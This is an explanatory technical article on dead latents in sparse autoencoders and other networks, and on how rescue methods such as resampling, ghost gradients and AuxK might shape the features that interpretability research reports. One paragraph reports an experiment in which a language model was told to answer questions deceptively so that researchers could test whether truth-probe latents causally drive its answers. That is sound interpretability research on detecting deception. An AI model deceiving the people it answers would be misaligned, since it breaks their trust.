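# Do methods that revive dormant units create the features interpretability reports?

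## Dormant units and the claims that are in question

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed rule and passes on the result, which is its activation. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. During training, some units' activations become zero, or close to zero, on every input. Researchers call these units dead or dormant and have developed various methods to revive them, such as overwriting a unit's weights or adding a term to the training objective.

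Dormant units occur in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and in pruned networks, from which engineers have removed connections to save computation. They also occur in interpretability, where researchers try to work out what a trained network computes internally. There the dormant units belong to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to analyse the first. If a revived unit in the autoencoder responds to legal language, for example, the researcher may have learned something about the first network, or only about the revival procedure.

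### Activations, directions and superposition

The activations of one layer on one input form a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. Interpretability researchers mostly study directions in that space, which are weighted combinations of units, because single units seldom have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many directions match things people can name better than single units do. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

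The leading explanation for why meanings sit on directions that cut across the units is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it happening in very small networks. They trained a network to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, since one active feature looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. Superposition works even better in large spaces, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, while the number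 of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons, and that methods based on superposition can find interpretable directions even where superposition is absent.

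### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer's activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, the task is to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by rebuilding each activation from a few active units out of many. Its hidden units are its latents. For an activation vector $x$ the computation is

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

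Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$ and settles when it fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector $d_i$, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it does fire. The decoder vectors together form the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ keeps most latents at zero, and three versions are in common use:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero, $z_i = \max(0, a_i)$, and relies on a penalty in the loss for further sparsity.
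- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps $a_i$ if it exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$ that training adjusts for each latent, and otherwise gives zero.

Training minimises a loss of the general form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

The first term is the squared length of the residual, the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. $S(z)$ penalises activity, usually through the sum of the latent activations; TopK omits it. The auxiliary term is optional. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the JumpReLU version, lists reviving dead directions among the auxiliary term's purposes.

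In this set-up, the language model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the loss does not depend on what the model does with $x$ afterwards. Bricken and colleagues left those downstream effects out on purpose so that they could use them later as a check.

Authors use "feature" both for a sparse autoencoder's hidden units and for whatever the model itself represents, so "latent" is the safer word for a hidden unit. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the number of active latents measures how much of the dictionary is in use, but identifying those latents with features of the model takes further evaluation, a distinction that matters for rescue methods.

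### Why silence lasts, and what it costs

Training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. In a ReLU sparse autoencoder the gradients for latent $i$, leaving the auxiliary term aside, are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,(x - \hat{x}),$$

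where $w_i$ is the encoder vector and $\mathbf{1}[a_i > 0]$ equals one when the latent fires and zero otherwise. If $a_i$ is negative on every input, both expressions vanish on every input. The latent's own weights then stop moving, however useful a small change to them might be. Under TopK the same thing can happen to a latent with positive values that never rank among the top $k$. Only a change elsewhere, such as a shift in the shared bias, can bring the latent back without help.

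Dead latents reduce a dictionary's capacity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found up to 90% of latents dead when they took no countermeasures, counting a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With countermeasures, the share was 7% in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents. They also cite an earlier dictionary of 34 million latents with only 12 million alive. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate that a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead can represent at most about 9,600 concepts. They add that the surviving latents may have to represent several concepts each, which brings back the superposition that the method was supposed to undo. Even the largest dictionary in Gao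 and colleagues' study left much of GPT-4's activations unexplained. When they substituted its reconstructions for the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

In an agent, the concern is that dormant units reduce plasticity, the ability to keep learning. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the share of dormant units rose steadily while agents learned Atari games. Deleting those units did not change the agents' scores. But when the researchers trained a network full of dormant units to imitate a better agent, it got worse over time, while a freshly initialised network kept improving. The two networks also differed in all their other weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the dormant units. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement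 Learning* (2024), a survey, accordingly leaves open whether dormant units cause the loss or only accompany it. Low activity also does not always indicate that a unit can no longer learn. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that resetting units based on their activity failed to restore learning in a newer agent architecture.

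### Three claims behind one reported feature

Suppose a latent fires on phrases like "submit the form by 3 March", and a researcher reports a "deadline feature" in the model. The researcher may be making one or more of three claims. The presence claim is that the activations contain information about deadlines. The own-unit claim is that the latent's direction is one of the model's own units of representation, rather than one of many equally good ways to describe the same activations. The use claim is that later computation depends on that direction.

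The presence claim can be false even when the other claims are true. For example, a model might have a direction for any date that follows the word "by", which responds to "pay by Friday" and "she was home by Friday" alike. The direction may be a genuine unit, and later layers may use it to predict the next word. But if the researcher's examples were mostly deadlines, the researcher might label it "deadline", which describes information that isn't there. A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "fires on 'stop'" still earned a high score.

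The own-unit claim would be false if the model had no deadline unit, only one direction for dates and another for obligations, each useful in many other contexts. Text about deadlines would activate both, so information about deadlines would be present, and pushing the activation along the sum of the two directions would change the model's output. The sparse autoencoder would still have a deadline latent, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with three colours and three shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six latents, two of them active at a time. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Both reconstruct the data, but the sparsity penalty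 favours the larger dictionary. The same group trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder vectors of a first and found that a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The own-unit claim is also the hardest to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues appeal to the intuition that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures, although both pairs span the same plane. Barez and colleagues give a formal version, which assumes that activations arise as $h = D^{*}z^{*} + \epsilon$, with a true dictionary $D^{*}$, sparse coefficients $z^{*}$ and noise $\epsilon$. A sparse autoencoder is identifiable if training recovers $D^{*}$ and $z^{*}$ up to reordering and rescaling. This makes the claim exact but requires a true dictionary to exist. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are really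 composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Even if a true dictionary exists, reconstruction alone cannot reliably distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

The use claim fails if an early layer computes a deadline direction, an intermediate step uses it, and nothing after the layer under study depends on it. The information is still present in that layer as a distinct unit, but deleting it there does not change the model's output. Research on probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property in a network's activations, encountered this problem years ago. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites evidence that probes can detect linguistic properties a model did not need for its task, so it removes the property and measures the effect on the model's behaviour.

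Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the sparse autoencoder latents that align with a probe also affect a model's answers. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and took a probe that detects truth in its activations. Of the 100 latents best aligned with the probe, 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting latents on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting probe-aligned latents to which the answer was less sensitive flipped about 6%, and deleting random ones flipped about 1%. Part of this difference probably arises because the alignment score ignores how often a latent fires. Deleting a selection that took firing into account flipped 17.6%.

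Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but swapping those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

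### Altering the instrument and altering the object

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers should ask how far the interpretation depends on the measurement "before any mechanistic inference". A sparse autoencoder is a measuring instrument in this sense. Reviving its dead latents changes the instrument but leaves the language model's weights and activations the same. A rescue method can therefore change which claims researchers are led to make about the model, but not whether those claims are true.

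A latent is "manufactured" if the rescue step shapes its direction or firing pattern so much that the latent misleads researchers about the model. The deadline latent would be manufactured if the rescue method, rather than the model, had joined dates to obligations. A researcher can look for this by changing the rescue method while keeping the model fixed, or by changing the activations while keeping the method fixed.

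An agent is different because resetting a dormant unit changes part of the network under study, as does regrowing a connection in a pruned network. The network really does compute whatever the revived unit goes on to compute, and an experiment that deletes the unit will measure a real effect. "Manufactured" can only mean that the unit exists because of the intervention, and that the network would have developed differently without it. It would be a mistake to generalise from the treated network to untreated ones.

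For agents and pruned networks, the question is what the intervention caused. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), it is whether the own-unit and use claims still hold for latents that would have stayed dead without rescue. This is a specific case of the question Dorrell (2026) asks about SAEs' odd behaviour in general, in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*: "does that reflect interesting neural network behaviour or an SAE-imposed distortion?"

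### The worry and the opposing view

Rescue methods mostly steer dead latents towards whatever the dictionary reconstructs badly, and some error always remains. The worry is that a revived latent will learn to reduce this error whether or not the error contains another unit of the model. Good reconstruction is little evidence that it does, because, as Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct perfectly while having no structure at all. The other standard scores may not expose the problem either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on real language models, with some of the dictionaries' components frozen at random values or held close to them. These dictionaries scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting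 known concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). If largely arbitrary directions can score this well, a revived latent with a convincing label and a good score may still owe its direction to the procedure that revived it.

The opposing view is that the training objective already guards against invented features. Rescue gives a dead latent a new starting point or a missing gradient, but the target of reconstruction is still the model's own activations, and once the latent fires again, the ordinary loss shapes it like any other. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that because the code must reconstruct the activations, the features it encodes must be present in them. A dictionary trained without rescue is also not a neutral baseline. With identical settings, Simon and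 colleagues found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure. They traced many of the deaths to how the random initial weights happened to lie relative to the average activation, and a latent that dies for that reason is not evidence against the feature it might have captured. Other suspected artefacts have also turned out to be real. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, which many took for a by-product of training. They deleted the subspace those latents span from the model's activations and trained a new sparse autoencoder on the rest. Very few such latents came back, whereas deleting the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents had no comparable effect.

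The argument from reconstruction establishes presence in a thin sense. A latent's value is a simple function of the activation vector, so whatever it tracks must be in the activations, and only the label can be wrong. Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger method might recover information the model cannot access, and chose the sparse autoencoder partly because its encoder resembles the model's own layers. But the six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries both reconstruct coloured shapes, and the loss contains no term for what later layers do. Reconstruction therefore doesn't settle the own-unit claim or the use claim. The experiment by Sun and colleagues links a whole subspace to the model but doesn't show that each latent within it is a separate unit.

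## How each rescue method changes a dead latent

How much a rescue method could distort a revived latent depends on what it writes into the latent's weights, where that content comes from, and how much ordinary training follows. Some methods copy a data point into the latent, some train it on the dictionary's errors, and some only make it easier for the latent to fire.

### Unused atoms in K-SVD

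The practice is older than sparse autoencoders. In 2006 Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published K-SVD, an algorithm that learns a dictionary of vectors, called atoms, for signals such as small patches of photographs. K-SVD has no encoder and alternates between two stages. The coding stage holds the dictionary fixed and searches for a few atoms that together approximate each signal. The updating stage takes one atom at a time, finds the signals that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute to them, and replaces the atom with the direction that best fits the remainder.

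K-SVD fits each atom to what the other atoms leave unexplained in the signals that use it, so an atom that no signal uses never changes. The algorithm therefore replaces any atom that too few signals use with the signal that the rest of the dictionary represents worst, scaled to unit length. It also replaces one of any two atoms that have become nearly parallel. Its inventors argued that, because signals far outnumber atoms and their model treats all atoms as equally important, an idle atom is a sign that the algorithm is stuck on a poor solution.

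The copied signal is usually a mixture of several true atoms. This may not matter much in K-SVD, because the next update stage recomputes the atom from the residuals of all the signals that now use it. A sparse autoencoder instead adjusts its decoder vectors in small steps, so the starting direction can influence a vector for longer.

### Resampling

A latent in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector as well as a decoder vector, and a replacement has to set both. Bricken and colleagues, working at the AI company Anthropic, did this in 2023 with a procedure they called resampling:

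1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. At their batch size of 8,192, that is about 100 million activations.
2. They computed the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. For each dead latent they drew one of those inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. They scaled the input to unit length and made it the latent's decoder vector.
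5. They gave the encoder vector the same direction, with a length of 0.2 times the average for live latents, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. They reset the optimiser's state for all the changed weights. The optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients, and without the reset the averages from the latent's earlier life would carry over.

Squaring the loss favours the inputs with the highest loss, so an input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be chosen. The short encoder vector limits how much the new latent disturbs the rest of the dictionary, since the latent fires only weakly on inputs like the one it came from. But with a bias of zero, a ReLU latent fires on every input whose centred activation has a positive dot product with the encoder vector, which can be a large share of the data. The sparsity penalty then has to narrow the set of inputs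 it fires on.

Training lasted a million steps, so even a latent resampled at the last checkpoint was trained on the ordinary loss for another 900,000 steps. A finished latent is therefore unlikely to be just a copy of the input that seeded it, though its starting point could still decide which of several possible directions it ends up with. Latents that died after the last checkpoint were not resampled. Bricken and colleagues suggest a similar role for the starting point when they connect resampling to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that training succeeds when some of the random initial weights happen to be well placed. On this view, resampling gives the dictionary more chances at a good starting point.

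Later versions change what goes into the latent. An algorithm in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) draws inputs uniformly, regardless of loss, and sets the decoder vector to the normalised residual instead of the input. It sets the encoder vector to a tenth of the decoder vector and the bias again to zero. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) restricts each decoder vector to some of the coordinates. Its method picks the input with the largest residual in the current batch and keeps only the coordinates that the dead latent may use. It switches resampling off while more than 80% of the latents are dead. Always taking the worst input in the batch is riskier than drawing one at random, because that input may be hard to reconstruct simply for being unusual.

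### Ghost gradients

Resampling changes dead latents only at a few points in training. Ghost gradients, which Jermyn and Templeton introduced in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), act at every training step. They add a loss term that gives dead latents a gradient, without overwriting any weights. A latent counts as dead here after 2 million tokens without activating.

Write $r = x - \hat{x}$ for the residual. The method runs the autoencoder a second time with only the dead latents, and replaces the ReLU with an exponential:

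$$g = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{dead}} \exp(a_j)\,d_j, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}} = \lVert \gamma g - r \rVert_2^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{2\,\lVert g \rVert}.$$

The exponential and its slope are positive everywhere, so even a latent with a very negative $a_j$ contributes something and receives a gradient. The factor $\gamma$ scales the dead latents' joint output to half the length of the residual, and training treats $\gamma$ as a constant. The method then scales the whole ghost loss to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss, which it also treats as a constant in this step.

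Anthropic explains the first rescaling as follows. The output is shorter than its target, so the loss falls if the dead latents become more active, and since an exponential can grow only if $a_j$ rises, training tends to push $a_j$ up towards the point where the latent fires again. The gradients make this more exact. With $u = \gamma g$, gradient descent moves the weights along

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial d_j} = 2\gamma \exp(a_j)\,(r-u), \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}}{\partial a_j} = 2\gamma \exp(a_j)\,d_j\cdot(r-u).$$

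Every dead latent's decoder vector moves towards $r-u$, the part of the residual that the dead latents don't yet cover. A latent's pre-activation rises only if its decoder vector already points partly in that direction. Summed over all dead latents, the push on the pre-activations is $\lVert r \rVert^2(\cos\theta - \tfrac{1}{2})$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $r$, so it is upward on balance only when the joint output lies within 60 degrees of the residual. In general, then, the decoder vectors have to turn towards the dictionary's errors before the latents become active again.

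Ghost grads are easy to implement incorrectly. *A note on ghost grads* reports that several independent implementations mistakenly added the decoder's bias to the dead latents' output. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ already includes that bias, so the dead latents learn to reproduce the residual minus the bias. The target for the revived latents therefore includes a parameter of the autoencoder, which doesn't come from the model. Anthropic's own code had a different bug that marked every latent as dead at the start of training, according to a February 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread.

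The ghost loss stops applying to a latent as soon as it fires, and applies again if the latent does not fire for another 2 million tokens. The method has no cutoff for revival, so some latents may revive shortly before training ends, with little time for the ordinary loss to reshape them.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues kept the residual as the target but dropped the exponential and the two rescalings. Their loss, AuxK, selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations on each input and trains them to reconstruct the residual together:

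$$\hat{r} = \sum_{j\,\in\,T} z_j d_j, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $T$ is the set of selected latents, usually 512. The rule of thumb is to choose a power of two close to half the width of the model's activations. A latent counts as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. The auxiliary loss is added to the total loss with a coefficient of 1/32, and it is normalised separately for each token because the size of the residual changes during training. The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to the computation needed to train the autoencoder, while ghost gradients roughly double it.

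To see what AuxK writes into a decoder vector, expand the square:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lVert r \rVert^2 - 2\sum_{j\in T} z_j\, d_j\cdot r + \Big\lVert \sum_{j\in T} z_j d_j \Big\rVert^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $d_i$ is $-2z_i r$ from the middle term and $+2z_i\hat{r}$ from the last. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and coefficient $\alpha$ therefore makes the change

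$$\Delta d_i = 2\eta\alpha\, z_i\,(r - \hat{r}).$$

Since $z_i$ is positive, the decoder vector moves towards the part of the residual that the selected latents don't yet reconstruct. While these latents' outputs are small, $\hat{r}$ is close to zero and the step points along the residual. Over many inputs, the steps add up to a weighted average of residuals, with more weight on inputs the latent's encoder already responds to.

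The encoder vector's update is proportional to $d_i\cdot(r-\hat{r})\,(x - b_{\text{pre}})$. If the decoder vector would help reconstruct the residual on some input, the encoder vector moves towards that whole input, including the parts that the live latents already reconstruct. The decoder thus takes its direction from the dictionary's errors, while the encoder learns to detect the activations in which those errors occur.

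This derivation treats the residual as fixed. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this explicit by stopping gradients from flowing through $r$. Otherwise, the live latents could lower the auxiliary loss by making errors that the dead latents can easily reproduce. The paper classifies a latent as dead after 100 training steps without activation on GPT-2 and 1,000 on Mistral.

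AuxK moves a dead latent's decoder vector towards the residual, as the ordinary loss does for a live one, but with a much looser sparsity limit. In several of their experiments Gao and colleagues allowed 32 live latents per input, while AuxK lets 512 dead ones fit the residual together. GPT-2's activations have only 768 dimensions, and 512 vectors can fit much of the variation in that space without any one of them matching a single feature. The stricter limit applies to a revived latent only once it enters the top $k$. As with ghost gradients, this can happen at any time up to the end of training.

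### What a residual contains

Suppose a model has two features, along the directions (1,0) and (0,1), and an activation of (3,1) contains three units of the first and one of the second. The dictionary has a live latent for the first feature and none for the second. That latent should output (3,0), but it outputs (2.5,0) because the dictionary was trained with a sparsity penalty on the sum of activations. Gao and colleagues note that this penalty shrinks all positive activations towards zero. With a penalty weight of 1, the latent's activation $z$ minimises $(3-z)^2 + z$, so $z = 2.5$.

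The residual is (0.5, 1), where the first component is the autoencoder's error on a feature it already has and the second is the feature it missed. A dead latent that exactly learns this residual ends up 27 degrees from the missed feature. Resampling would start the latent further away, at 72 degrees, because it copies the whole activation, (3, 1).

The remaining error depends on how often the two features occur together. If the revived latent fires only when the second feature is present, and the first accompanies it 2% of the time, the average residual is about (0.01, 1) and the tilt almost disappears. If the two features always occur together, the tilt remains.

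The ordinary loss then trains the latent, and may or may not correct the tilt. On an input of (0,1), where the second feature occurs alone, the tilted latent can produce at best (0.4,0.8). The residual of (-0.4,0.2) turns the decoder vector back towards (0,1). On an input of (3,1) there is no such correction. Two latents along the true directions need activations of 3 and 1 to reconstruct it, a total of 4. Using the tilted latent reduces the total to about 3.6, which lowers the sparsity penalty. A single latent along (3,1) needs only about 3.2. If the two features always occur together in the data, the ordinary loss therefore favours a merged latent with or without rescue, and the rescue method is not solely responsible for the mixture. Rescue does more harm of its own when it revives a latent so late that the inputs that could correct it have little time to do so.

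TopK has no such penalty, and AuxK was designed for TopK, so the shrinkage error does not carry over directly. But TopK causes other errors. Suppose the dictionary has a good latent for each feature, but only one latent can be active per input. It then reconstructs (3,1) as (3,0), and the residual is (0,1), a feature that the dictionary already contains. AuxK would train a dead latent towards a duplicate of the existing latent for that feature. The duplicate points in a real direction of the model, but it would be a mistake to count it as a new feature.

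### Losses for rare and negative latents

A revived latent may fire just often enough not to count as "dead" and then fade again. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) calls such latents "dying" and applies the AuxK formula to them as well. To find them, he ranks latents by how often they fire and fits a Zipf curve, in which the frequency at rank $n$ is proportional to $1/(n+\beta)^{\alpha}$. For GPT-2, he found $\alpha$ close to 1 and $\beta$ close to 6.8. A latent is dying if it is in the quarter of latents that fire least and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts for its rank.

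This lets the residual influence revived latents for longer, until they fire about as often as expected. It also assumes the curve is right for rare features. The curve fits the middle of the distribution very well, but many of the rarest latents fall below it. Ayonrinde takes this shortfall as evidence of underuse, but the same shortfall would appear if the model had many features that rare.

AuxK applies a ReLU before it reconstructs the residual, so latents with negative pre-activations receive no gradient from it, as Simon and colleagues point out. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, encountered this problem in models that process images and text. They first tried the raw negative values, but the dead latents' joint output became 7 to 14 times as large as the residual. They rejected softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, because it turns a pre-activation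 of zero into about 0.69, and these offsets add up over a large dictionary. They settled on a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01.

In a synthetic test, Yao and colleagues confirmed that persistently negative latents now receive a gradient, but this doesn't guarantee revival. In the formula for $\Delta d_i$, a negative latent has a negative activation, so its decoder vector moves away from the remaining residual. Its pre-activation rises only if the decoder vector already points towards that residual. If the vector points the other way, the latent can help reconstruct the residual by becoming more negative, and it stays silent in the main reconstruction. Ghost gradients avoid this because they use an exponential, whose output is always positive.

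Another variant, the revival loss in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026), trains each dead latent to reconstruct a whole input instead of the residual, using the input in the batch that excites the latent most. As in resampling, the latent's new content comes from a complete data point, but here it is learned through gradients. That content will include whatever the live latents already represent.

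### Raising activity without a target

Some methods only push dead latents to fire and rely on ordinary training to make them useful. The Kempner Institute's *Handling Dead Codes in SAEs*, a page from a software toolbox, describes a simple example. The method averages the pre-activations of the latents that did not fire in the current batch and subtracts a small multiple of that average from the loss, so raising those pre-activations lowers the loss.

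The term's gradient moves the encoder vector towards the average centred activation in the batch and raises the encoder bias. If that average is zero, only the bias changes, so the latent becomes easier to trigger but its encoder vector stays the same. The term doesn't include the residual or the decoder vector. The latent therefore revives with the decoder vector it had before, and the ordinary loss trains it from there.

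The Kempner Institute's page recommends a coefficient between 0.0001 and 0.001, and says that if the value is too high, the model may "hallucinate features" to satisfy the extra term. It reports no experiment on this, but the mechanism is plausible. A large enough coefficient would make latents fire whether or not they improve the reconstruction, and a researcher could still find a pattern in the inputs on which they happened to fire. The page also advises users to check that revived latents are not just dense noise, and suggests reducing the coefficient to zero once the share of live latents has settled, which would stop the intervention before training ends.

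Judging whether a latent is dead from a single batch also affects healthy latents. A latent that fires once in 100,000 activations will be silent in about 96% of batches of 4,096. The term then pushes it to fire more often, even though it may be tracking a rare feature correctly.

The recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) goes further and has no test for death at all. It uses JumpReLU latents with thresholds $\theta_i$ and adds a "pre-act loss":

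$$\mathcal{L}_P(x) = \lambda_P \sum_i \max(0,\ \theta_i - z_i)\,\lVert d_i \rVert, \qquad \lambda_P = 3\times 10^{-6}.$$

As printed, the formula subtracts the activation $z_i$, which is zero while the latent is silent, so the term lowers the threshold and shortens the decoder vector. The term's name suggests that the formula should subtract the pre-activation $a_i$ instead, in which case it also raises $a_i$ directly. Either way, the term acts throughout training on every latent, live or dead, whenever that latent is inactive, which in a sparse dictionary is almost always. Anthropic therefore makes the coefficient very small.

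### Preventing death at the start

The same 2025 recipe is designed to prevent latents from dying. Before training, it sets each encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of a data sample, where $m$ is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents are then active on every input, and a sparsity penalty that grows from zero throughout training gradually reduces that number. Initialisation also helped Gao and colleagues, who started each encoder vector parallel to its decoder vector and found that this and AuxK together accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents.

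Another approach changes the rule that decides which latents fire. In Ayonrinde's Feature Choice autoencoder, each latent selects a set number of tokens in the batch, so every latent fires. He uses it as an optional last stage of training, without any auxiliary loss. MinFire, a variant tested in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), is milder. It modifies BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch, by first reserving a place for each latent's strongest positive activation. Both methods train the latent with the ordinary reconstruction gradient and no separate target. But they make it fire on the inputs that match it best even if its feature is absent from the batch, so a latent for a rare feature may also learn from inputs that only resemble that feature.

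Some dictionaries use no rescue step. An April 2024 recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread leaves out both resampling and ghost gradients because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reports that Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, had no separate loss for dead latents either. Its designers relied on matching the initial encoder and decoder weights and gradually increasing the learning rate and sparsity penalty. A rescue loss cannot have shaped a latent's direction in these dictionaries, though how training began may have influenced it.

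## Theory of why latents die and what rescue can repair

Many latents are dead before the first training step, so how training begins matters. One theory explains these early deaths and which of them a rescue method can reverse. Separate theoretical work addresses whether a dictionary whose latents are all alive has learned the right directions.

### Latents that start out dead

Simon and colleagues attribute the large differences in dead latents between models mostly to the average activation. In some layers, a few dimensions have large values that barely change from one token to the next. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The other dimensions then have little effect on whether a latent fires. A latent whose random encoder weight on the large dimension is 0.01 receives about +10 from it on every input and always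 fires, while a latent with a weight of -0.01 receives about -10 and never fires.

The general version splits the pre-activation in two. The biases start at zero, so with $\mu$ for the average activation,

$$a_i = w_i\cdot x = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every input, while the signal depends on the input's content. Their relative size depends on $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations.

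The share of dead latents follows in a few steps. Encoder vectors start as random unit vectors. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed vector $v$ is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert v\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The shifts of different latents therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and a typical signal has one of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. A latent with a shift of $-t$ gets above zero only on inputs whose signal exceeds $t$. Among $N$ inputs, the expected number of these is

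$$N\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\sqrt{d}}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Simon and colleagues count the latent as dead if this number is below one, which happens when $t$ exceeds $C\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ with $C=\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is about 4.26. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts cancels the dimension and gives

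$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma).$$

This is $\Phi(-0.53)$, or about 30%, for $\gamma = 8$ and $\Phi(-0.28)$, or about 39%, for $\gamma = 15$. The choice of $N$ matters little, since $C$ rises only from 3.72 to 4.75 as $N$ increases from 10,000 to a million inputs.

Under TopK, a latent also has to rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much that nearly the same $k$ latents win every time. The bar then lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above the average shift, and

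$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi(t_k - C/\gamma).$$

With 64 active latents out of 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42. The formulas then give these shares at the start of training:

| $\gamma$ | Below zero on every input | Never among the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| no limit | 50% | 99.2% |

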